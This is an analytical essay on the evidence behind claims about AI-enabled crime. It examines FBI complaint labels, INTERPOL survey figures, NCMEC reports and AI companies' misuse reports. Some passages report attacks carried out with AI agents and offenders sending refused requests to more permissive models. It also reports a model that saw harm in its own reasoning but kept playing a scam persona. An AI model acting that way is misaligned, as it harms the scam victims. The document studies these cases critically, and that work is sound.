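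RUSI also cites leaked internal chats from the BlackBasta gang, whose members discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, fix code and check stolen addresses. The chats are valuable because forum researchers rarely see inside such a group. But they come from one gang, and the commentary as a whole relies on expert judgement illustrated with cases, as Europol does. A reader who wants samples and published methods from Europol should want them from RUSI too, even though RUSI's conclusion is more reassuring.

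### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Researchers had learned to distrust cybercrime figures long before chatbots were widely used. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) showed that a survey of losses can be badly wrong even if its respondents are a fair sample of the population.

Their main example is a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If 19 others lost $500 each, the total comes to $11.9 billion, most of it from one person. If that person misremembered and lost only $5,000, the estimate should have been $2.9 billion.

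Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, staff discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers because they did not appear to describe genuine cases. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of total losses, more than tripling it.

Rare crimes are even harder to survey. If 1% of people have been victims and another 1% falsely say they have, up to half of the reported victims may not be real victims. A survey that simply asks about AI-enabled fraud has this problem because such fraud is only a part of all fraud. Its victims also often can't tell whether the offender used AI.

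Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate of losses that comes without a median, the middle value when the losses are ranked. If the average is several times the median, a few large losses make up much of the total. The same check is useful for police reports, even though nobody extrapolates from them to a whole country. For example, one victim who lost £1 million would account for about a tenth of the £9.6 million lost in British fraud reports that mentioned AI. Counts of victims are less easily distorted, because a person who exaggerates a loss still adds only one victim.

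*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, tried to produce sounder figures than earlier studies. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the work after sceptics suggested that those studies had exaggerated the problem. The paper separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that the internet had changed and from wholly new ones. It also separated victims' losses from what everyone spends on protection.

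Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, summarises the figures in a set of slides. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and "cybercrime" in the narrow sense cost ten cents. Spending on defence came to about $100 per person. A single total for everything that involves a computer would have hidden these differences. A total for everything that involves AI could hide similar ones, because it would combine a fake video that cost someone a pension with a scam email whose grammar AI had improved.

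The defence figure also matters to the argument for early warnings, because that argument depends on what a response costs. People were spending far more on protection than criminals were taking. Some of that money was no doubt well spent, since losses would presumably have been higher without any protection. But a false alarm is expensive if it leads thousands of companies to buy software.

### Threat assessments without a unit

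Europol's threat assessments have had academic critics from the start. Van Duyne (2007) asked whether the first one, published in 2006, used a proper method and reliable evidence, and whether it improved on the descriptive reports it had replaced. Van Duyne and Vander Beken (2009), in *The incantations of the EU organised crime policy making*, examined the 2006 and 2007 editions and concluded that neither could support meaningful statements about organised crime.

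Their most basic complaint was that Europol had not settled whether it was counting groups, people or offences, so nobody could say which of these a "growing threat" referred to. They give a Dutch example of what can follow. In 1988 a task group reported on a questionnaire about organised crime, and worded its report so that the 189 forms it had received looked like 189 criminal organisations. The prosecutor in charge had the report leaked to the press.

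How much AI-enabled crime an assessment reports depends on what it counts. If a gang uses a chatbot to write one phishing message and sends it to 10,000 people, an analyst could count one gang, one use of AI or 10,000 attempted frauds. Unless the assessment specifies which, the same campaign could appear as a single case or a surge in crime.

The two critics also objected to the secrecy. Europol would not give them even the blank questionnaires it had sent to member states, so van Duyne obtained them under Dutch freedom of information law. The forms differed between the two years, which made the answers hard to compare, and the second form had more than 50 explanatory footnotes. Member states also negotiated over the final text.

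Finally, they argued that no event could prove the conclusions wrong. Europol treated a criminal group as a threat if police could not break it up. But a market in which new groups replace those that police break up is also a threat, so either outcome would confirm the assessment. Statements that AI is "transforming" crime can have the same problem. If police find many cases, the statement looks right, and if they find few, an analyst can reply that AI has made offenders harder to catch.

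Europol answered some of this criticism by publishing indicators and academic comments in its 2025 assessment, but outsiders still cannot test its ranking without scores or weights.

### What the assessors can say in return

Europol could defend its forecasts by replying that its assessments were never meant as a count. Van Duyne and Vander Beken quote the 2007 edition, where Europol presents the assessments as part of a "forward looking approach" that lets police act before crimes happen. This reply would not support Europol's claim that AI has already multiplied the volume of abuse images.

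The assessors have a better argument, which is that criminal use of AI can change faster than researchers measure it. A minister who relied on the CrimeBB data up to December 2025 would have concluded that few criminals were getting much out of AI coding tools. By July 2026, using these tools was routine on many of the same forums. An analyst who had predicted this change from what legitimate programmers were doing would have been right months ahead of the researchers, though there would have been much less evidence to support a prediction of a wave of newly capable beginners.

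Assessors can point out that forum posts are also a selected sample, since they come from offenders who like to talk. A minority of those offenders may dominate the discussion. On Dread, for example, 8.8% of the accounts wrote 48.4% of the material. AI companies' reports of misuse on their own services may reveal offenders who never post. The forum researchers, however, publish how they chose their material, so readers can judge who is missing.

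The researchers don't always wait for measurements before warning of a danger either. In the University of Edinburgh's announcement, they tell industry not to panic yet about criminals' use of AI, and say the immediate danger comes from companies and members of the public who adopt poorly secured AI systems. That may be good advice, but it is a forecast. Hughes and colleagues found almost no practical discussion of attacking such systems in the threads they read.

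An informed guess can also turn out to be correct. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues suspected that about half of all property crime had moved online, though no survey could then confirm it. By the time of their follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), victim surveys in several countries had confirmed it. The researchers presented the idea as a hypothesis in 2012, and they call it a guess in *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the new results.

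## The case for relying on what AI companies see

Only the company that runs a chatbot can watch an offender use it. Its records include what he asked for, whether the model refused, how he reworded the request and what he asked for the next day. Forum researchers rely on what offenders tell each other about AI, and detectives on what they find on seized laptops. A misuse report, in which an AI company describes harmful uses it has found on its own service, is therefore the closest thing to direct observation of AI-enabled crime.

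In one dating fraud, an AI company was able to report numbers that no victim survey could have produced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the video calls that Claude could not.

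Offenders are also candid with chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. One user gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Others had it write daily reports listing each victim and the sum they hoped to take in a final demand, which they called the "kill". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers propagandists who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they planned to stay hidden.

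AI companies can sometimes see a plan before it harms anyone, whereas police case files lag behind events. Anthropic, for example, banned several propaganda networks while their operators were still building them.

### From a flagged request to a published case

An investigation can start with a classifier, a program that checks messages for signs of forbidden use. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to Claude. Other cases start outside the company. Investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with a lead from WhatsApp. So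 the number of cases a company finds depends partly on how hard its partners look.

Investigators then work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single Claude account because they were registered within ten weeks and hosted on the same infrastructure. Investigators often have to look beyond the company's own service, since prompts do not show what happened to a message after the offender sent it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated posts led to a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia.

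Once the company has banned the accounts and told the authorities or other firms, it decides whether to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting cases this way is sensible for a warning, but it means they can't be used to describe ordinary misuse. The number of publications doesn't show how common misuse is either, because OpenAI issues both collections of cases and separate reports such as *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

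Anthropic has also published a larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenAI, two scam cases, February 2026 |
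|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Given for some cases, such as 16 in an Iranian surveillance case | 832, a subset of those banned | A "cluster" in each case, plus one business customer in the romance scam |
| Total use | Messages counted in some cases; no total for all users | No total for bans or users | No message totals |
| Selection rule | Most notable and novel | Enough detail to classify | None in the executive summary |
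| Technical indicators | Web domains, network addresses and malware names for many cases | Techniques only, with users anonymised | Names of fake dating services and sample images |
| Victim confirmation | Most victims unnamed; Anthropic contacted some | None | Offenders' own figures, unverified; FBI alert about one scam |
| Stated confidence | "High" or "medium" for some attributions | No confidence levels | "Likely" or "very likely" |
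| Judgement of uplift | Speed, scale and depth, judged case by case | Part of a risk score from 0 to 100 | AI content not the decisive factor |

Google and Microsoft see more because they also defend other organisations' computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on use of the company's Gemini models, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. A newer edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. Microsoft (2026) bases its *Digital Defense Report* on security data from billions of users and millions of organisations. This breadth helps both companies see attacks that did not involve their own chatbots, but they have to infer the use of AI in those attacks from what the attacker left behind. Google, for example,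 has identified an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and "believe[s]" that somebody used AI to develop the attack.

A company that can read the prompts may still know little about the damage. OpenAI introduces the Indonesian scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It later explains that its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggests that they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Scam workers who report to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate, and not everyone they targeted was necessarily defrauded. OpenAI's opening claim is stronger than the evidence for it, much as in the police assessments.

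### How much the companies think AI adds

The companies have become more alarmed over the past year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found offenders adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase", in which attackers were using malware that called on AI while running. Its February 2026 update, however, described the last quarter of 2025 mainly in terms of attackers' "productivity gains". By May the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use, a phrase that could cover either a few large operations or many small ones.

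Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), published in the spring, reported that AI helps attackers research faster, write better lures and sort stolen data, but that a human is typically still involved. Anthropic went further in September, concluding that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In most of the hacking cases it covered, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself.

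Accounts of individual attacks partly support this case. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But establishing uplift requires comparing this with what the same people could have done without AI. For that comparison, Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement that such campaigns until recently would have needed many skilled operators.

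The CrimeBB researchers, by contrast, found that beginners mostly failed to get useful results from AI. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic looked for notable attacks, while the researchers mostly read posts by ordinary forum members. Anthropic has shown that some people with modest resources can now run large attacks. To show that AI generally turns beginners into capable attackers, it would also have to count the beginners who tried and gave up.

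Guru and colleagues report that technical skill is a weak guide to risk. The correlation between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their sample may understate the link. If investigators notice some accounts because the user is skilled and others because the requests are dangerous, the sample will leave out unskilled users with harmless requests, who would strengthen the correlation.

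A small comparison by OpenAI comes closer to a test. Some AI-written social media posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The same model wrote all of them, so the use of AI could not explain the difference, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. AI may still have saved the propagandists a great deal of work.

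Bans offer a better opportunity to test whether a scam gang depends on a model. When a company cuts off a scam gang, it could ask WhatsApp how many messages the gang sent in the weeks before and after. A lasting fall would suggest that the gang depended on the model. If the number recovered within days, the gang had either found another model or never needed one.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

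The best-known report of AI misuse is also one of the hardest to check. In it, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out a largely automated espionage campaign. According to AI CERTs, a company that offers professional certificates in AI, Anthropic said Claude performed up to 90% of the tactical steps. If a model can do that much of a break-in, a spy agency or a gang can attack more targets without hiring more people.

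Guru and colleagues wrote about the case again in June 2026. They write that the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to openly available security-testing tools. The agent then worked through an intrusion from scouting to taking data, deciding what to do next as it went. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 and called it the riskiest user Anthropic had seen.

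They do not name the victims or say how many there were, and they publish none of the logs. They have decent reasons. A ministry may not want it known that spies got in, and a full log of a successful attack could teach others to repeat it. But this leaves outsiders with little to examine, and AI CERTs reports that some researchers urged caution because of "limited independent validation".

That criticism is fair, and it applies most to the report's best-known claim. A victim's own records could confirm the break-in, and very rapid activity would suggest automation, but only Anthropic has the conversations that would show whether a person or Claude chose each step.

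The 90% figure also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent runs 900 routine checks while its operators make 100 decisions, including whom to attack and what to steal. AI has taken 90% of the steps, but the humans made the most important choices. Anthropic observed in September 2026 that humans in its cases still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

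The score of 100 is not separate support either, because Anthropic designed the scale and did the scoring. The campaign looks ordinary by a more neutral measure, ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Guru and colleagues found that the group behind the campaign used 30 of these techniques, while the median account in the study used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because of how the agent linked the stages together, which the catalogue has no entry for.

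Later evidence makes the report more believable. Anthropic found in September that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone activist. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it, so researchers can test whether such attacks are feasible. But the later cases come from the same company and the same kind of records. For one of them, a Russian espionage operation, Microsoft had described the method of theft in July, which gives some outside support to Anthropic's account of the attack but not of how much of it AI did.

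The November report contained enough evidence to justify warning governments that a model could carry out much of an intrusion, but not enough to treat the 90% figure as a measurement. Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by letting an outside investigator read the logs in confidence, using a definition of a "step" agreed beforehand.

### A rise from 33% to 56%

The study of 832 accounts is the closest thing to trend data in these reports. Each account's score adds up how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

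Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They added the three parts of the score, rather than multiplying them, so that an account with working malware and no known victim would still stand out. This makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but scores can therefore rise without any increase in harm. The 56% also depends on where the line for medium risk falls. If many accounts sat just below it in the first six months, a small change in behaviour would have moved a large share of them above it. The typical account changed little, with a median of 16 techniques in both periods.

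They also conclude that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but their figure shows only that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose, which can happen even if the number of such accounts falls. For example, if 600 of the accounts came from the first six months and 232 from the second, about 200 would have been medium risk or higher in the first period and 130 in the second. Publishing the number of accounts in each period would remove that doubt.

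The study is more useful for showing how unusual the published cases are. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, while 560 sought help writing malicious software. A reader who knew only the September cases, which cover a somewhat later period, would probably guess the reverse.

### Offenders the companies cannot see

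Many offenders do not need a company's service, because anybody can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where the developers never see the prompts. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working. OpenAI found that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

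Stricter safeguards can therefore make misuse appear to fall when it has only moved to other models. The operators of the platform for virus researchers changed their software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A company that counted only the requests that reached Claude would have recorded a fall in misuse.

Even on the company's own service, an account is an unreliable guide to who the offender is. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some hackers used stolen access keys, so their requests appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their conversations, so investigators can't read them later.

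Better detection raises the number of cases a company finds, just as harder searching raises police seizures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. Because this is a running total, it can only go up, so it cannot even show whether OpenAI is finding cases faster than before.

Companies also have an interest in how serious misuse looks. Google and Microsoft sell protection against hackers. Anthropic's cases support its argument that only vetted users should get the most powerful biological models, and the report describing those cases also accuses seven Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities without permission. But a company that reveals too much misuse may frighten customers and face lawsuits. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, and they may affect which cases companies publish more than what they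 write about them.

Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust, because a company trying only to look vigilant would have left them out. Anthropic discloses that Claude helped Chinese security agencies over many sessions without its safeguards intervening. It also reports that in some of the dating conversations it sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the persona.

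### Figures that would show a trend

Anthropic already has the beginnings of a better method. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered a defined population and period, and its results included harmless activity. If Anthropic repeated the same search every year, readers could compare the results over time.

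For crime, companies would need to publish their total use and keep the detector constant. Suppose a company handles 1 billion conversations in one quarter and its detector finds 2,000 confirmed fraud attempts. The next quarter it handles 1.2 billion, and an improved detector finds 3,000. The reported count would rise by 50%. But if the company also ran the old detector on the new conversations and found 2,160, the comparable rate would have fallen from 2 to 1.8 per million conversations.

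The old detector would miss new kinds of fraud, so staff should also check conversations that no detector had flagged. At two cases per million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would usually contain none, so the company would have to sample more heavily where fraud is more likely, such as in messages asking strangers for money, and correct its estimate for the uneven sampling. It should report refused and completed requests separately, because attempts can rise while successes fall.

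Offenders move between providers, so one company's figures could be misleading. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would need to use the same definitions and publish figures for the same months. Analysts could then compare a fall at one company with any rise at the others. Offenders who had switched to a model on their own computers would still be missing from all four companies' figures.

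## Do counts of cases show how much crime uses AI?

AI companies seldom publish a total to compare their misuse cases with. Official bodies do have totals, and three of them have given figures for AI's involvement in 2025. INTERPOL announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints "AI Related". The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse online, received 1.5 million reports with some connection to AI.

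None of these figures is a count of crimes in which an offender used AI, though a minister who saw them in a briefing would probably read each one that way. INTERPOL very probably counted countries. The FBI counted complaints that mention AI for any reason. Most of NCMEC's reports came from a single company that was checking its own training data, and nearly all of that company's reports were false alarms.

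### Twenty countries

In a June 2026 report, INTERPOL writes that 55% of cybercrime cases "involved AI in some capacity, 47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The figure comes from an INTERPOL survey that 36 African countries answered.

That breakdown makes no sense for cases, because a police force can come across AI "occasionally" but a single fraud either involved it or did not. The chart beside the sentence shows five possible answers (frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure), which are the usual choices for a question about impressions.

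The most likely explanation is that police in 20 of the 36 countries said they saw AI at least occasionally, and someone at INTERPOL then wrote "cases" instead of "countries". The arithmetic also fits, because 17 out of 36 is 47% and three out of 36 is 8%, and these rounded figures add up to 55%, although 20 out of 36 is closer to 56%.

This is an inference, because INTERPOL does not print the question's wording beside the chart or the number of countries behind each answer. The matching fractions are also weaker evidence than they look. With 36 respondents, 37 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 correspond to some number of countries, so two percentages picked at random would both fit about one time in seven.

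The same survey's question about scam centres provides better support. INTERPOL's chart shows that 8% of respondents called them "extremely present", 17% "very", 33% "moderately" and 14% "slightly". These add up to 72%, which INTERPOL reports as the share of African countries that reported scam centres. The two questions have the same kind of answer, but INTERPOL treated this result as a share of countries and the other as a share of crimes. It could remove the remaining doubt by publishing the questionnaire and the number of countries that gave each answer.

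Suppose each of the 36 countries handled 1,000 cybercrime cases. Suppose also that the 17 that answered "occasionally" found AI in 10% of their cases, the three that answered "frequently" found it in 40%, and the other 16 found it in 1%. AI would then appear in 3,060 of the 36,000 cases, or 8.5%, even though 20 of the 36 countries, or 56%, answered "occasionally" or "frequently".

Those percentages are invented, but no sensible percentages would produce a 55% share if caseloads were equal. Even if the three "frequently" countries found AI in every case and the other 16 found it in 5%, the "occasionally" countries would need to find it in 94% of theirs. Real caseloads are far from equal, so the survey answers can't establish the true share. It could be much higher than 8.5% if, for example, one of the three "frequently" countries handled most of the continent's cybercrime.

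Counts also depend on whether police can recognise AI. In the same survey, 94% of agencies reported lacking adequate digital forensics tools. INTERPOL writes that only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and that most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated content. Officers without this training could easily miss a cloned voice or wrongly attribute a well-written email to a chatbot.

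INTERPOL adds that the 55% "represents a dramatic increase from previous years", but gives no earlier figure. The survey supports a more modest claim, that police in about 20 of the 36 responding countries believe AI appears in their cases at least occasionally. That is a decent reason to train investigators across the continent, even without evidence of an increase.

### How the claim grew

The press release of 3 August 2026 changed cases that "involved AI in some capacity" to crimes that AI was "enabling", which implies that AI helped the offender. It also called them "reported" cybercrimes, which made an answer about impressions sound like a count of police records.

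The press release changed a second claim. In the report, INTERPOL says that from 2024 to 2025, losses rose from $192 million to $484 million and identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, the theft of login details and automated deception. The press release attributes the rise in losses to the same three causes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of incidents involving AI. Its software picked up the story from press coverage and wrote a summary headlined *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*. The headline presents AI as the cause of the crimes, and the summary describes criminals' use of AI as "resulting in $484 million in losses", although that figure was INTERPOL's total for all cybercrime.

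The OECD's monitor classes a report about a survey as an "AI Incident", its category for harm that has already happened. Anyone who counts entries to measure AI harm will therefore count that report as one more event. The OECD does mark the entry's text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

Each change was small enough that a hurried editor might have let it through. But a reader who sees only the final claim, with its percentage and dollar figure, has no reason to suspect that it began with officials choosing between "rarely" and "occasionally".

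### What the FBI's label means

The FBI's figures are better in one important respect, because they count complaints and include a total. Of the 1,008,597 complaints the bureau received in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) had the AI label. Reported losses from those complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total.

A complaint gets the label if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". This definition, from an appendix, confirms that the label is looser than any of the three meanings of AI-enabled crime. It would cover the complaint about the fake fund, whose trading robot did not exist, and even a complaint stating that the caller was not an AI.

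The FBI calls "AI Related" a descriptor, meaning a tag for the medium or tool behind a crime. It can be added only after someone has chosen a crime type. The FBI writes that its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data such as the crime type and the adjusted loss. It doesn't specify whether an analyst, the victim or a keyword search adds the AI label. The method matters because an analyst might exclude a complaint about an imaginary robot that a keyword search would count.

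Dividing the labelled complaints by the total for each type of crime gives a strange ranking.

| Crime type | All complaints, 2025 | With AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
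| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the first example the FBI gives of how criminals could use AI. Yet it comes near the bottom of this list, along with phishing, probably because an email written by a chatbot looks like any other, so the recipient sees no sign of AI to report. By contrast, someone who finds a fake nude picture of herself online knows she never posed for it. The ranking probably reflects how visible AI is to victims at least as much as how often offenders use it.

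The shares are also approximate. The FBI's table of AI complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, which is 8,868 (40%) short of the total number of AI complaints. Its table of all complaints is 24% short. According to the FBI's notes, each complaint has one crime type and nobody can add the AI label without choosing one, so every labelled complaint should appear in the table. The notes do not explain the gap.

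### Too low, too high, or both

Most commentary on the FBI's number has assumed that it is too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article in the security trade press, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible, because many victims can't detect AI and many never file a complaint.

However, the FBI's own argument for an undercount is weak. Investment complaints with a reported AI connection accounted for $632 million, while all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion. The FBI treats this gap as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. But the gap shows only that most victims did not mention AI, and it would be just as wide if the other fraudsters had never used it.

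A figure can be a minimum only if everything in it belongs there. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the FBI counted mentions of AI and did not confirm that AI was used.

Some of those mentions will refer to what the fraudsters claimed to be selling. Investment fraud, where "AI" is a selling point, accounts for 71% of the losses with an AI label, and complaints that also mention cryptocurrency account for 74%. INTERPOL describes two African schemes, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, whose promoters used deepfake videos of national leaders and influencers to advertise fake AI trading platforms. An American complaint about a similar scheme would deserve the AI label because of the videos, but it would get the label even without them because it mentioned AI trading.

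Copyright and counterfeiting is an even odder category, because the 63 complaints with the AI label account for $10.1 million, or 38%, of the category's $26.7 million in losses. The FBI does not describe these complaints. Some could come from people who believe that an AI company copied their work, and those would not be reports of someone using AI to commit a crime.

The count of cases misses some AI-enabled crimes and wrongly includes some complaints. Nobody can tell which error is larger without checking a sample for both.

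Complaints with the AI label reported an average loss of about $39,900, nearly double the $20,700 for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI helps criminals steal more from each victim, because much of the gap comes from the larger share of investment fraud among the AI complaints. Investment fraud, in which the average victim lost about $118,500, made up 19% of the AI complaints and only 7% of the total. Outside investment fraud, the averages were much closer, at $14,500 with the AI label and $13,100 overall.

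The different mix of crimes explains about two-thirds of the difference in average losses. Most of the rest arises within investment fraud, where labelled complaints had an average loss of about $145,000. AI may have helped those fraudsters, or a few very large losses may have raised the average. The FBI publishes no medians, so its figures do not meet the test that Florêncio and Herley proposed for loss estimates.

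In the most familiar AI fraud, a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. In its pages on AI, the FBI puts claimed losses from "distress" scams, which include calls of this kind, at just over $5 million. Even if every caller used a cloned voice, that would be less than 1% of the losses with an AI label.

The count also depends on who complains. The AI label appears on 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger, compared with 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or over. Teenagers may encounter more AI-enabled crime, such as threats to share fake nude pictures. They may also be quicker than older people to suspect that AI was used.

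A comparison with Britain suggests how much the definition matters. The 956 British fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor are roughly 0.3% of those the national service receives in a year. The FBI's share is about eight times as high. The two services cover somewhat different crimes, but fraudsters who work in English can target both countries, and it would be surprising if they used AI eight times as often on Americans. Counting every complaint that mentions AI will produce a higher total than counting only those in which the victim blames it.

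### Why one year gives no trend

The FBI did not record the AI label before 2025, and its three-year table for complainants aged 60 or over shows only an asterisk for 2023 and 2024. The series therefore cannot show whether AI-enabled crime is rising or falling in the United States.

The 2026 figure will provide a second data point, but news coverage could increase mentions of AI without any change in crime, as it could in the British fraud reports.

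The FBI could produce a longer series now from the more than 10 million complaints it has received since 2000. If the label requires only a mention of AI, staff could search the older complaints for the same terms and count how many would have qualified each year. The counts would show what victims believed rather than what offenders did, but staff would be applying the same rule to every year. A jump soon after a heavily publicised deepfake case, for instance, would suggest that publicity was affecting the count.

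### One company's 1.1 million reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a rise of more than 300-fold in two years. The reports come through the CyberTipline, which American technology companies must by law use when they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services.

The public learned of the jump in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. According to Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the newspaper described AI-generated images of abuse in its headline as "flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such material had "proliferated at an alarming rate".

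About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports had come from Amazon, and for six months hardly anyone outside the company knew what they concerned. In January, a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), revealed that Amazon had been scanning pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. Its software had reported anything that resembled known abuse material, and none of the reports concerned AI-generated images.

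The scan relied on hashing, which turns a file into a short code that software can compare with the codes of known images without anyone having to look at the images. Amazon accepted loose matches to avoid missing anything. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said it had filed 1,098,047 reports from this scanning in 2025. When its staff later reviewed them, they confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found that the other 99.6% were false positives. Amazon then retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

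NCMEC's count rose by about 1.43 million between 2024 and 2025, and Amazon's scanning accounts for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of that increase. The exact share is uncertain partly because NCMEC's published categories for 2025 add up to about 1.43 million reports rather than 1.5 million. Amazon's *CSAM Transparency Report 2024* also shows that the company was already scanning training data and reporting what it found. Pfefferkorn notes that its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, but it is unknown how many of those are among NCMEC's 67,000 for that year.

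Almost none of that was criminal. The 4,376 confirmed files do show real abuse, and whoever put them on the web committed a crime. But Amazon's software found them by matching them to known images of real victims, and they are connected with AI because a company nearly used them as training data. The crimes were not AI-enabled, because no offender needed AI to commit them.

### How one tick box misled so many people

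The CyberTipline's form has a "Generative AI" box, which its technical instructions define as meaning that a file contains material believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed companies and NCMEC for a study in early 2025 and found that companies also ticked the box for other reasons, including written requests for abuse material and attempts to upload a known image to a chatbot. Companies can use a free-text field to explain what they mean, but Amazon's reports gave NCMEC's staff little information, and neither the file nor its hash.

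NCMEC had therefore known for a year that the box was ambiguous. Amazon knew that it was scanning training data and could have said so in one sentence. Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Yet NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in the week before Bloomberg published its article.

The New York Times printed a correction a day after its story. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the correction, which explained that the figure included attempts to create material as well as finished images. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, which involved neither.

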